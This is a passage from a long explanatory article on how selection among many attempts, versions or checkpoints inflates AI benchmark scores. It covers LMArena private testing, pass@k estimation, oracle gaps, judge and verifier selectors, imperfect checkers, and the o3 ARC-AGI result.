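In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so ordinary noise can explain the difference. This does not answer the objection, because selecting the highest score turns noise into an advantage. A company that published only the 1069 would gain four places without improving its model. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the highest score among 27 equally good versions would be expected to be about 22 points too high.

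The two sides also disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and reported a gain of about 100 points from ten versions, though elsewhere in the paper they give about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. The objection is serious because the expected gain is proportional to the spread. A gain of 100 points from ten versions implies a standard deviation of about 65, while 50 points from 20 versions implies about 27. If the versions differed in quality, part of the gain would be real.

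LMArena itself estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is plausible. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical versions would gain about 14 points on average. If the versions differed in quality, luck would add less.

LMArena also argued that the bias fades as new users vote. If a company had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena planned to mark the rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after its release. How well this works depends on whether the votes from private testing still count. If a rating combines 3,000 of those votes with 2,000 new ones, about 60% of the inflation remains, or roughly 7 of the 11 points. A rating based only on the new votes would have none of this inflation.

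New votes would not remove any advantage a model gains from being fitted to the kinds of questions Arena users ask, because the same kinds of users would cast those votes. Singh and colleagues found that raising the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain on the live leaderboard could differ.

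LMArena is right that private testing helps companies find their best model, which benefits users. The part of the winner's lead that comes from real quality lasts. But private testing still makes the leaderboard a poor guide to which company generally builds better models, because one company may have chosen from 27 versions and another may have had only one.

### Remedies

Researchers can remove most of these distortions, but no single remedy removes them all:

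| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| A selection rule fixed in advance | The freedom to pick the most flattering result afterwards | Luck in the scores that the rule uses |
| Fresh runs on the same questions | Luck in the original measurement | Fit to those questions |
| Held-out tasks, scored after the choice | Luck in the original measurement and fit to the development questions | The advantage of having had more tries |
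| Equal numbers of tries | The advantage of choosing from more candidates | Inflation on both sides |

Athanor combined the first three. Zhou and colleagues averaged repeated evaluations and decided before the search began that they would choose the submission using the development tasks and report its result on the held-out tasks. This rule prevented them from looking at the held-out scores of all four agents' submissions and reporting the highest, though it did not make the development scores less noisy.

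Fresh runs help only if researchers report them whatever the result. Someone who repeats an evaluation until the score is high enough is selecting again, like the agents that resubmitted unchanged methods. Researchers should also leave the original score out of the new average, because they chose the candidate for that score.

For leaderboards, Singh and colleagues recommend publishing the scores of all private versions and limiting each company to, for example, three at a time. If the versions are equally good, the expected inflation falls from about 2.0 standard errors with 27 versions to 0.85 with three. Publishing every score would also let readers see how many versions a company had tried.

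A fairer comparison between Claude and the human researchers would need few new experiments. Chen and colleagues could repeatedly draw six of the agents' 163 methods for deception at random and average the best scores from each draw. Comparing that average with the best score among the six human ideas would equalise the number of candidates, though Claude would still benefit from having seen earlier results. To remove that advantage, they could ask Claude for six ideas before it has seen any scores and train a model with each idea three times, as they did for the researchers' ideas.

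## Success in any of several attempts, and the oracle score

Researchers also draw small groups at random from a larger set of attempts to estimate pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. In the earlier ten-task example, the system solved eight tasks by this measure with k = 10, compared with four on its first attempts.

### Estimating pass@k

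The obvious way to measure pass@5 is to run a model five times on each task and count the tasks it solves at least once. But each task then contributes only a yes or a no, and another five runs might give a different result. A steadier method is to make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate how often a random group of k attempts would include a success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

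C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. If fewer than k attempts failed, every group of k includes a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark's pass@k is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

Suppose three of ten attempts at a task succeed. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Using the 30% success rate to calculate 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%. That method's estimates are too low on average because it in effect allows the same attempt to be chosen more than once, so a group of five can contain fewer than five distinct attempts.

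### Why pass@1 does not determine pass@k

Models with the same success rate on a single attempt can differ greatly in pass@5, depending on how their successes are spread over the tasks:

| How an average of 30% arises | pass@1 | pass@5 | All five attempts succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 30% chance of success | 30% | 83% | 0.2% |
| Half the tasks have a 60% chance, the rest none | 30% | 49% | 4% |
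| The model always solves 30% of tasks and never the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The first model can solve any task occasionally but none reliably. Extra attempts don't help the third model, but a user who knows which tasks it can do never needs to check its work. The first and last rows also show the highest (83%) and lowest (30%) pass@5 possible with an average of 30%.

A published pass@5 of 83% could come from a model that succeeds on 30% of single attempts or on 83% of them. If an expert scored 60% on the same tasks, a reader could not tell from the pass@5 whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right on a given attempt.

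### The oracle and the single expert

When every answer is either right or wrong, an oracle choosing among k attempts succeeds exactly when at least one of them is right, so its expected score is pass@k. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise equates pass@N with choosing the best of N responses by a task's true reward. On tasks with graded scores, the oracle's expected score is the expected highest of k scores.

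Pass@k is an upper bound for any selector that has to submit one of the k attempts, because the selector can't submit a right answer if every attempt is wrong. (A system that combined several wrong attempts into a new, right one could exceed it.) The bound can be far above what selectors achieve in practice. GPQA's questions have four options each, so a program that guessed at random, independently each time, would have a pass@10 of 94%. The experts OpenAI recruited for GPQA Diamond scored just under 70%, so the program would have the higher score without using any knowledge of science.

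The simplest fair comparison is between an expert's single attempt and the model's pass@1. Researchers who use pass@k need a human score of the same kind. They can give each task to several experts and calculate the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen experts solves it. The pass@k formula works here too, with n as the number of experts and c as the number who succeeded. This is more practical than asking one expert to attempt each task k times, because people remember their earlier attempts, so later ones would not be independent. In BioMysteryBench, a question counted as "human-solvable" if at least one of up to five specialists solved it, so the closest model score is pass@5.

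If a proof checker or a set of tests picks out the model's successes, the expert should also be able to submit work to it and try again after a failure.

### More attempts, more successes

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, showed how far pass@k can rise. (The title alludes to the monkeys who would eventually type any given text if they hit keys at random for ever.) They drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from the models of the time and found that the share of problems with at least one success kept growing. For most models and tasks, a simple curve fits the growth:

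pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data. Growth lasts so long because some problems have a very low chance of success. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success, and one that solves it 0.1% of the time needs 693.

On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source software projects, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of issues with a single attempt at each. It fixed 56% when it had 250 attempts at each issue and only one had to succeed. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%, from a system that used stronger models.

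Comparing 250 attempts with one can be fair. If tests can identify a correct fix, a user may care only about what it costs to get one. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of issues for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. The same reasoning could justify comparing one expert with hundreds of attempts by a cheap model, if the report gives both costs and the checker would be available in practice.

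Brown and colleagues argue that a higher pass@k translates directly into better performance where software can verify the answers. But a programmer with a new bug may not yet have tests that identify the right fix. The benchmark's own tests could also give different results for the same program on 11.3% of the issues. This gave some wrong fixes many chances to pass by luck. The results were similar without those issues, so the inconsistent tests do not explain the rise to 56%.

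The gap between the oracle score and the score for a single chosen answer can be wide on mathematics problems with no automatic checker. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated 10,000 answers per problem instead of 100, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When one answer was chosen by voting or with a scoring model, the share solved rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

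Some of these successes may not reflect any ability to solve the problem. Pythia-160M, a tiny model, was right on 0.27% of single attempts at the mathematics problems, but it got 57% of the problems right at least once in 10,000 attempts. Only the final answer counts, and many answers are short, so lucky guesses presumably contributed. The evidence for Llama is more reassuring. Brown and colleagues read 105 of its correct solutions to easier, grade-school problems and found valid reasoning in more than 90%.

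### The o3 result on ARC-AGI

A score from many attempts isn't always pass@k. In December 2024, OpenAI's unreleased o3 model was tested on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, on 100 non-public tasks.

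OpenAI did not publish how o3 chose its answers when it scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, but outside observers concluded that it submitted the answer that came up most often among its 1,024 samples. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes this as her understanding in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) reaches the same view from the sample counts and OpenAI's earlier use of voting, correcting its initial description of the result as a pass@ score. A pass@1024 score of 87.5% would have shown only that at least one of the 1,024 samples was correct on that share of tasks. Voting needs no answer key, so anyone willing to pay for 1,024 samples could use it. ARC-AGI does allow two guesses per task, which gives every contestant a small benefit similar to pass@2.

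Going from six samples to 1,024 raised the score by 12 points. ARC Prize later estimated that the higher score cost $4,560 per task and the lower one $26, while a person would solve the tasks for about $5 each.

Whether o3 did better than humans depends on which humans it is compared with. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people on the original public tasks, and participants averaged 64.2% on the 400 evaluation tasks. On the same 400 tasks, o3 scored 82.8% with six samples and 91.5% with 1,024. But according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the benchmark's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved every task. The private tasks are a different set, so the comparison is rough, but o3 was probably behind a very good human solver. It had also trained on 300 of the 400 public training tasks. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so none of these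 human scores represents the performance of a profession.

The o3 model that OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one that had scored 87.5%. It used less computing per question and had no direct training on the puzzles. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium, so someone who bought access because of the 87.5% would have received a much weaker puzzle solver. At the high setting, it returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, which would be a score of about 30% if unanswered tasks counted as failures. ARC Prize kept the 82% off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished first tended to be the easier ones.

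Neither setting reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version from March 2025. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a third version of the benchmark, reports that people take about 300 seconds per task on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 30 on the original.

ARC-AGI-2's human figure is the most generous kind of pooled score. Between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and the organisers kept only tasks that at least two of them had solved, so the human score is 100% by construction. A task that only two of ten people solved would qualify, although the average person would have a 20% chance of solving it and two randomly chosen people would have a 38% chance that at least one of them solved it.

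### Right once and right every time

For some uses, one success among several attempts is not enough. A program that processes invoices overnight has to be right every time, so the relevant statistic is the probability that all k attempts succeed. For a task with c successes in n attempts, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). In the earlier example of three successes in ten attempts, two attempts drawn at random include at least one success 53% of the time, but both succeed only 7% of the time.

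*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of consistency in November 2026 with 544 questions that most people find easy. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, made up of an original and three variations on it (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

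The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in four tries was enough. When they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variations in a family, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. A user who can check the answers and ask again can expect something close to 100%. The 85.8% average is a better guide for someone who can't check the answers and needs every one in a series to be right.

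Even small error rates add up over a series. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. Errors that always fall on the same questions reduce consistency less, but retrying won't fix them. On this benchmark, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where more reasoning time helped the models much less than it did on text.

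Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The exam therefore concentrates on known weaknesses, and the 86% does not describe easy questions in general. The figure also does not show that the models do worse than people, who make slips too. A comparable human figure would have to come from people who answered every variation repeatedly.

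### A best checkpoint for every subject

An oracle can also choose among a model's checkpoints. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports such an oracle beside choices a developer could really make. In its experiment, an AI agent collects training data in five subjects to improve a small model, trains it, sees its scores on one set of tests, and repeats this for five rounds. The researchers then measure the checkpoints on a second set of tests that the agent never sees.

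They report three results for each agent. "Final" is the checkpoint from the last round. "Proxy Best" is the checkpoint with the highest average on the tests the agent could see. "Domain Best" takes the highest hidden-test score in each subject from whichever round achieved it. For Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent, the hidden-test scores were as follows, averaged over three training seeds:

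| | Mathematics | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 | 45.2 |
| Final | 58.7 | 30.1 | 40.8 | 22.7 | 70.5 | 44.5 |
| Proxy Best | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
| Domain Best | 62.1 | 35.4 | 44.4 | 26.2 | 72.1 | 48.0 |

The last checkpoint is slightly worse on average than the model the agent started with. Picking a checkpoint by the visible scores instead gives a gain of 1.7 points. Domain Best suggests a gain of 2.8, but its 35.4 in science and its 72.1 in code may come from different rounds, so there may be no single checkpoint with all five scores. Wang and colleagues therefore call it an oracle, not a model anyone could deliver. If an expert-made model averaged 47.5 on these tests, Domain Best would appear to beat it even if every checkpoint the agent produced scored lower.

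A developer could keep several checkpoints and send medical questions to one and programming questions to another, since the subjects are easy to tell apart. This would be a legitimate system, but the developer would have to use the visible tests to choose the checkpoint for each subject. Domain Best is based on choices made with the hidden tests, so it would still overstate what such a system achieves.

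Wang and colleagues tested three agents on three base models and five subjects, for 45 combinations. In 43 of them, the subject's best round was not the round with the highest visible average. Settling on one checkpoint lowered scores by 2.0 points on average and by as much as 6.9.

The real loss is probably smaller, because selection inflation raises Domain Best. With five equally good checkpoints, the highest score would be about 1.2 standard deviations of noise above a typical one. A standard deviation of 1.7 points would therefore be enough to produce the whole 2.0-point loss. The hidden coding test has only 164 problems, so 1.7 points is about three problems.

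### Luck in the oracle's own score

An oracle that picks among models relies on their success rates on each problem, which researchers can only estimate from a limited number of answers. Picking the highest estimate therefore introduces selection inflation on every problem. An oracle that picks among answers with a reliable key avoids this, since a right answer is still right if the model found it by luck.

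*Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage* (Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban, 2026) measures how much of an oracle's apparent advantage comes from such luck. The researchers trained the same model five times on the same geometry problems, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training data. Each resulting model then answered each of 240 test problems 16 times. The researchers counted a problem as covered if a model's estimated chance of solving it was at least 10%, which means at least two right answers in 16.

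By this measure, an oracle that chose the best of the five models for each problem covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single model. This suggested that the five had learned to solve different problems, and that a system that sent each problem to the right model could do much better than any one of them.

To test this, the researchers pooled the 80 answers to each problem, split them at random into five groups of 16, and calculated the gap again as if each group were a model. Shuffling the answers removes any real difference between the models, so any remaining gap is due to chance. Suppose ten of the 80 answers to a problem are right, an average of two per group. A random split still gives at least one group four or more right answers about half the time. With the threshold at 20%, the problem would then count as covered in the oracle score, even though every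 group has the same underlying success rate of 12.5%.

The shuffled answers produced an average gap of 9.6 points, so chance alone can account for most of the 11.3-point gap. Two other checks support this. When the researchers chose the models on half of the answers and scored them on the other half, the gap was only 2.0 points. When they collected 64 new answers from each model on each problem, the gap fell from 11.3 to 5.8 points, and shuffling reproduced 4.7 of those points. Adding models to the pool widens the gap for the same reason. Going from two models to five raised it by 5.8 points in the real data and by 5.1 in the shuffled data.

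These results do not prove that the five models are interchangeable, because the shuffling test detected a real gap of about five points in only half of simulations. The excess over the shuffled gap recovered only 14% to 35% of real gaps of two points or more in the simulations, so it is not an estimate of the real gap.

The test can detect real specialisation when there is enough of it. Cakiroglu and colleagues trained two more models for longer, one on geometry and the other on a broader set of visual mathematics problems, and each became the better of the two on its own kind of problem. The oracle gap was 5.4 points, compared with 3.2 after shuffling, and none of 2,000 shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. A second test, which also kept each model's total number of right answers fixed, gave the same result, so the gap was not just due to one model being better overall. This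 gap is less than half the 11.3 points that came mostly from luck, so the size of an oracle gap alone is a poor guide to whether the models have different strengths.

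## What a deployed selector recovers

A deployed selector, unlike an oracle, has only the information available when someone uses the system. It usually scores between a single attempt and the oracle, but it can score below a single attempt.

### Six ways to choose

The simplest selector is a majority vote, which submits the answer that comes up most often. This works if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors over many different answers, the vote will almost always be right given enough attempts. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, adding attempts makes the vote almost certain to be wrong. Voting also needs answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays.

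A selector can also use the model's own confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far these probabilities are from an even spread:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢⱼ),

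where n is the length of the answer in tokens, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of token j at position i. If the model has no idea what comes next, every pᵢⱼ is 1/V and the measure is zero. It rises as the model concentrates its probability on a few tokens. The selector submits the answer with the highest value.

On mathematics problems with clear final answers, Kang and colleagues found that choosing the most confident attempt was less accurate than a majority vote, since a few wrong answers with misleadingly high confidence can skew the choice. Combining the two methods worked better than voting alone. They rank N attempts by confidence and give the attempt in place r a weight of (N − r + 1)^w, where w controls how much confidence matters. With five attempts and w = 1, the weights are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the two most confident attempts agree on one answer and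 the other three agree on another, the first answer wins by nine votes to six. With w = 0, every attempt has one vote and the second answer wins by three to two.

A judge model is a language model that reads the question and the candidate answers, then either scores each answer separately or compares them side by side and picks the best. A trained verifier does a similar job, but developers first train it on answers already marked right or wrong so that it can predict those marks. Kang and colleagues warn that such verifiers become unreliable when new tasks differ from the training examples.

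For programs, a selector can run each candidate on test cases and check its output against the expected result, though a program that passes may still fail on an untested case. The most reliable selector is a formal proof checker. The system writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program checks that each step follows from axioms or earlier steps by fixed rules. A proof that passes is correct unless the checker has a bug.

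### Rescued minus spoiled

A selector can rescue a task by replacing a wrong first attempt with a right one, or spoil a task by replacing a right first attempt with a wrong one. No other replacement changes the score, so

change in tasks solved = rescued − spoiled.

Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, applies this accounting to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from Alibaba, answered each question five times in each of three runs, giving 594 cases. The first answer was right in 283 cases, and at least one of the five was right in 301. An oracle would therefore rescue 18 cases and spoil none.

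A judge from the same model family rescued five of the 18 but spoiled 15 of the 283:

283 + 5 − 15 = 273.

Using the judge was worse than submitting the first answer. A majority vote got 273 cases right, the same number as the first answer. The five answers were identical in 520 of the 594 cases, so a selector could rarely change the result. The judge replaced only 5.3% of the right first answers with wrong ones, but right first answers were nearly 16 times as common as cases where the first answer was wrong and another was right. The judge corrected five of those cases, so to do no worse than the first answer, it could have replaced at most 1.8% of the right first answers with wrong ones.

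If the judge had been equally likely to rescue and to spoil, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would have occurred about 4% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than the 4% suggests, because each question appears three times. It is much clearer that no selector could have helped much, since even the oracle's 51% is far below the nearly 70% scored by the experts OpenAI recruited.

The same model left more room for selection on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems. Hu compares several selectors on 2,888 cases, again with five attempts each:

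| Selector | Rescued | Spoiled | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | | | 2,089 | 72.3% |
| Judge of a different size or family | 175 | 118 | 2,146 | 74.3% |
| Generated tests | 80 | 2 | 2,167 | 75.0% |
| Judge from the same family | 199 | 98 | 2,190 | 75.8% |
| Public tests | 235 | 0 | 2,324 | 80.5% |
| Oracle | 339 | 0 | 2,428 | 84.1% |

The judge from the same family replaced 4.7% of correct first attempts with wrong answers, about the same rate as on GPQA. But in 11.7% of all cases here, the first attempt was wrong and an oracle could have picked a correct one, compared with 3.0% on GPQA. The judge picked a correct answer in 59% of these cases, compared with 28% on GPQA.

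The public tests are examples that come with each problem. Using them to choose between answers recovered 69% of the oracle's gain and never replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Hu does not consider this a fully deployable selector, partly because the examples may overlap with the hidden tests that decide the score. A programmer with a new task may also have no such examples.

Model-generated tests are a more realistic substitute, but they recovered only 23% of the oracle's gain. Using them spoiled just two cases, largely because the selector seldom changed its choice. It kept the first attempt in the 64% of cases where there were no usable tests or no candidate passed them. The generated tests' results on individual programs matched the official results only 53% of the time, compared with 93% for the public tests.

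On difficult mathematics problems, the judges did worse than a majority vote, but Hu improved the vote by first using software to group mathematically equal answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5. This changed 57 of 750 first attempts from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong, a net gain of six percentage points.

### When the checker accepts wrong answers

A system can also keep trying until a checker accepts an attempt, rather than choosing from a fixed set. If the checker accepted only correct answers, the system could in principle continue until it was right. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examine what happens when the checker is imperfect, as tests and judge models are, and accepts some wrong answers.

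Suppose an attempt is right with probability p, and the checker accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. An attempt is both right and accepted with probability pt, and both wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The system submits the first attempt that the checker accepts, so the chance that its submission is right is

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

If each attempt has a 10% chance of being correct (p = 0.1), and the checker accepts every correct attempt (t = 1) and 5% of incorrect ones (f = 0.05), then 0.1/0.145, or 69%, of accepted attempts are correct. The system stops at the first attempt the checker accepts, which takes about seven tries on average, so allowing it a thousand wouldn't help. An expert who gets 75% of such tasks right would stay ahead of it however many attempts it was allowed.

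The limit is lower on harder tasks. With the same checker:

| Success rate per attempt | Average attempts until one is accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 95% |
| 10% | 6.9 | 69% |
| 1% | 17 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 20 | 2% |

Large numbers of attempts raise pass@k mainly by adding tasks on which each attempt rarely succeeds, and most of the answers the checker accepts on these tasks are wrong. If 10% of attempts succeed, the checker must accept fewer than 0.6% of wrong answers for 95% of the answers it accepts to be right.

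Extra attempts can do harm if a wrong answer is worse than none. When a system makes only a few attempts at a task beyond its ability, the checker will often reject them all, and the user learns that the system has failed. With more attempts, the checker eventually accepts a wrong answer.

### How often model reviewers are wrong

The 5% in the example is far better than current models achieve when reviewing difficult code. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten models as reviewers. For each of ten AI agents, they collected 109 wrong implementations of programming requests and paired each with a correct implementation of the same request by the same agent. Hidden tests, based on those of the original software projects, determined which were correct. The reviewers could write and run their own tests before accepting or rejecting the code.

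The reviewers accepted between 40% and 95% of the wrong implementations and rejected between 1% and 58% of the correct ones. The last column below uses the formula to show how often accepted code would be right if 10% of attempts were right to begin with:

| Reviewer | Wrong code accepted | Correct code rejected | Accepted code that is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77% | 8% | 12% |
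| GPT-5.6 | 55% | 42% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 58% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 2% | 10% |

GPT-6 Astra rejected correct code almost as often as wrong code, so its apparent strictness did little to distinguish them. Opus 5.5 was best at telling correct code from wrong code. If it had to choose one implementation from each pair by picking the one it accepted, or at random if both got the same verdict, it would be right about 58% of the time.

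Judging Cuadron and Gupta's pairs is harder than reviewing typical code because agents had submitted every wrong implementation as finished work. The set therefore leaves out mistakes that agents noticed and corrected themselves. Reviewers would probably catch more errors in rough drafts, but a selector choosing among finished submissions will face the same kind of mistakes as in this test.

Selecting can be harder still when a model reviews its own attempts. Each of the three GPT models accepted 68% to 82% of its own wrong implementations, compared with 37% to 52% of those by other models. Most of the other reviewers were little or no more lenient toward their own work, though many of them accepted nearly everything.

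### Why a judge that looks accurate can choose badly

Developers often validate an LLM judge by comparing its scores with true quality over a large collection of answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows that a judge can do reasonably well on this check and still be poor at choosing among answers to the same question. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena questions on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question.

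The two figures differ because 81% of the variation in the reference scores comes from differences between questions, rather than between answers to the same question. Suppose a judge gives 90 to every answer to an easy question and 40 to every answer to a hard one. Its scores will correlate well with quality, but they will be useless for selection, because a selector only chooses between answers to the same question.

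Landesberg measures a selector's usefulness by its recovery:

recovery = (chosen answer − random answer) / (best answer − random answer),

where each term is an average quality. GPT-5's recovery was 21%. It gave identical marks to two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same question, which often left the choice to chance. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same mark, the chosen answer will have an expected quality of 0.74.

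Asking the judge to compare two answers directly worked much better than asking it to mark each one separately. In a test on 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer, and the improvement was less reliable with four answers to choose from. Still, GPT-5 could evidently distinguish between many answers that it had given the same mark.

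### Choosing an answer or solving the question again

A judge may also raise a score by solving the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tests for this by running judges with and without the candidate answers. In its main experiment, Qwen3.5-27B answered 1,837 six-option questions about videos eight times each.

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, single attempt | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, majority vote of eight | 58.9% |
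| GPT-5.6 Sol answering alone | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol choosing among the eight answers | 62.0% |
| Oracle choosing among the eight answers | 78.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher when selecting among Qwen's answers than either model did alone, recovering 28% of the gap between a single attempt and the oracle. Its lead over the majority vote is less certain. Judges sometimes gave an answer that was not among the candidates, and the lead is no longer statistically significant when such answers get no credit and the test corrects for multiple comparisons. Phi-3.5-V, a much weaker judge, gained 19 points from seeing the candidates but still scored seven points below the majority vote.

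A selector may be unable to recover much of the remaining gap. Eight random guesses would include the right answer on 77% of six-option questions, so some of the right answers in Qwen's pool are presumably lucky guesses, with no better reasoning for a judge to detect than the wrong answers have.

On TempCompass, another set of video questions, a model called Muse Spark 1.1 acted as the judge, choosing among the answers from Qwen's eight attempts. It scored 87%, compared with 79% for the majority vote. But Muse Spark scored about a point higher when it answered the questions without seeing Qwen's answers, so Qwen's attempts added nothing. When a report says that a model beats experts with the help of a judge, readers therefore need to know how well the judge does alone.

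### Choosing among formulas, checkpoints and models

The same difficulty arises in scientific work, where no program can confirm that a candidate is right. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask models to find formulas that describe scientific data. They score each formula on how well it fits unseen data. The best published formula gets 50 points, and a perfect fit gets 100. A separate validity score measures whether the formula respects scientific constraints, such as never predicting a negative value for a quantity that must be positive.

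For each of 118 problems, the researchers had GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, produce 20 formulas in independent runs. The same model then acted as the selector. It received the problem, the training data and five formulas at a time, picked a winner from each group, and then chose among the four winners.

When the number of formulas rose from five to 20, the oracle's score rose by 4.5 points for fit and 5.3 for validity, while the score of the model's own choice rose by less than two points on either measure. The comparison favours the oracle, which can pick one formula for fit and another for validity, whereas the model has to pick one for both. But this can't explain the whole shortfall, because in 60% of the groups of five, another formula was at least as good as the model's choice on both measures and better on at least one.

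Stronger models seem to lose less accuracy when they choose which formula to submit. On 66 of the problems, Huang and colleagues also scored the formulas that models had tried and discarded during a single run. The best formula in the run fitted the unseen data 14 points better than the submitted one for GPT-5.4-mini, but only three or four points better for GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. These gaps are somewhat inflated because the best formula was selected by its score on the same unseen data.

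A developer training a model has to decide which checkpoint to keep without knowing how later ones will turn out. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to write programs in ten rounds of up to 20 steps, rewarding it for correct programs. Within a round, the success rate tended to rise and then fall. Lin tried a rule that uses only information available during training. Each round starts from the best checkpoint of the previous round and normally ends three steps after the step at which the previous round peaked.

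| | Final model | Best checkpoint in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rule (five runs) | 11.8% | 37.8% |
| With the rule (three runs) | 22.2% | 49.0% |

The rule nearly doubled the final score, but the final model still scored less than half as high as the best checkpoint in hindsight. The true gap is smaller because selection inflation raises the hindsight score. The live result is also uncertain, with a 95% interval from 14.1% to 28.0%. In another of Lin's tests, the model scored 25% before any training, so ten rounds of training with the rule may not have improved the model.

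Selectors that choose among models can fail because the available data don't show which model will be right. *When Offline Selectors Cannot Beat the Best Single Model* (Crosse, Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba and colleagues, 2026) uses five models that predict which students will drop out of a course. Across 16 versions of the task, an oracle that chose a model for each student was on average 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, but none of the trained selectors beat that model. In the main version, the selectors were right about 75% of the time and the single model 76%.

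Students with similar records often had different best models. For a typical student, only 39% of the ten most similar students shared that student's best model. Three training methods gave almost the same accuracy, and ten times as much training data did not help. Crosse and colleagues conclude that a better selector would need new kinds of information about the students.

### Fifty submissions or ten thousand

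In 2024, the choice of selector made the difference between a middling result and a gold medal for an OpenAI system. OpenAI tested a version of its o1 model, with extra training in programming, on that year's International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Contestants may submit up to 50 programs for each problem, and the grader counts their best results. The system generated many programs and chose 50 by running them on the public examples and on tests it had written, and by scoring them with a trained model.

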